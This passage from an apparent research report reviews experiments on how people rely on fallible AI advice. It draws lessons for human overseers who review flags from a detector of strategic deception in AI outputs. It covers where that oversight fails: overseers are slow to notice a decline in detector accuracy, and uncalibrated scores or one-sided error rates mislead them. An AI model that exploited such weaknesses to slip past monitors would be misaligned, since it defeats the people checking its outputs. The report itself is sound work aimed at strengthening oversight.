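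Advice raised the average d′ from 0.95 to 1.83, but the sceptical instruction did not increase the gain, which was 0.85 with the instruction and 0.89 without it. The instruction may have slightly reduced over-reliance, since wrong advice did about 0.07 less harm, but that difference could be zero. It may also have increased under-reliance by a little more, since correct advice helped by about 0.13 less, a difference less likely to be chance.

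These effects are tiny, so the experiment is better evidence that the instruction did nothing than that it did harm. In one of the four experiments, the result favoured the instruction. The tables in *Interacting with fallible AI* show that the two groups used advice almost identically, and that both could partly tell good advice from bad. When advice contradicted their earlier answer, both groups adopted it about 74 percent of the time if it was right and about 34 or 35 percent of the time if it was wrong.

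The Paderborn paper contrasts its result with a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues, in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance on a language model. That disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout, whereas the Paderborn participants read their instruction only at the start. This suggests showing overseers information about errors next to every flag instead of only in training materials.

### Noticing that advice has got worse

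The Paderborn experiments also tested whether people notice a change in an AI system's accuracy. Participants' reported trust changed little when accuracy fell from 90 to 75 percent, but changed more after further falls to 60 and 45 percent. The paper's abstract says that trust rose, while its results and conclusion say that it fell. In *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the TRR 318 research centre, Peters says that participants trusted the AI "less and less", and that trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. Trust therefore probably fell, although the sign of the published estimate fits a rise if the comparison was made as the paper describes.

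People used the advice about as successfully after the bad period as before it. Their d′ fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was poor and returned to 2.0 afterwards. As in the deepfake experiment, the trust people reported did not match how they used the advice.

People may have been slow to notice the first fall in the AI's accuracy because they had little evidence of it. The researchers describe feedback only for practice trials, so in the main task participants could judge the advice only by comparing it with their own opinion. Someone with a d′ of 0.95 and no bias is right about 68 percent of the time. If their errors are independent of the AI's, they will disagree with advice that is 90 percent accurate on about 8.5 of every 24 images, mostly because they are wrong themselves. They will disagree on 9.8 if the advice is 75 percent accurate, and on 12.4 if it is 45 percent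 accurate. Few people would notice the first increase, which is about one image in 24, but the second is easier to see.

An overseer who can't tell which flags are right faces the same problem. The less able they are to recognise deception, the less they can learn about a detector from disagreeing with it. To measure a decline, a developer would have to mix in test cases with known answers, but these are hard to make for strategic deception.

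Seeing errors also doesn't guarantee that people will use them well. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) found that a wrong AI classification reduced people's attentional capacity, but found no sign that this helped them judge the classification. People can even learn to repeat an AI system's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which participants who had worked with a biased system kept making more of its errors than an unassisted group after its advice stopped.

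A warning may weaken this lasting effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a task in which people classified images made of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice about one type of image. Without the AI's help, people misjudged only 4 percent of those images. People who had the advice misjudged 32 percent if they had been warned about AI errors and 35 percent if they had not. The gap was larger once the advice stopped, when the warned group misjudged 15 percent and the unwarned group 24 percent.

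### What an overseer should see

An overseer's screen should show both error rates, because people given only one have to guess the other. None of the experiments above gave participants both. An overseer who had both would still have to combine them with a base rate.

A developer could do this arithmetic in advance and show the expected share of correct flags, which was 47 percent in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. The game-show experiment came closest to testing this, because it told people how many of the AI's five answers were right. That led them to use poor advisers less but did not lead them to use the good one more. A developer would also have to update the figure as the base rate changed. Where investigators can establish the truth, they can count how many recent flags were right.

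If a detector gave a score instead of a binary flag, each overseer could apply their own threshold. Two of the experiments described earlier tested versions of this. The probabilities in Manghi's experiment did not make people more accurate, and the confidence levels in Loconte and colleagues' experiment were random, so they could not have helped anyone.

An overseer also learns little from a raw score without a record of how often outputs with similar scores were false. In the earlier table of 100 answers, 80 percent of the answers that scored 8 to 10 were false, as were 20 percent of those that scored 5 to 7 and 1.5 percent of those that scored lower. Showing the percentage for an answer's score range would be far more informative than showing "9 out of 10", but the percentage would remain accurate only for outputs like those in the record.

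There is only indirect evidence for marking outputs that a monitor has not examined. It comes from the headline experiment with "TRUE" stamps, which marked verified headlines but did not test a mark for unchecked ones.
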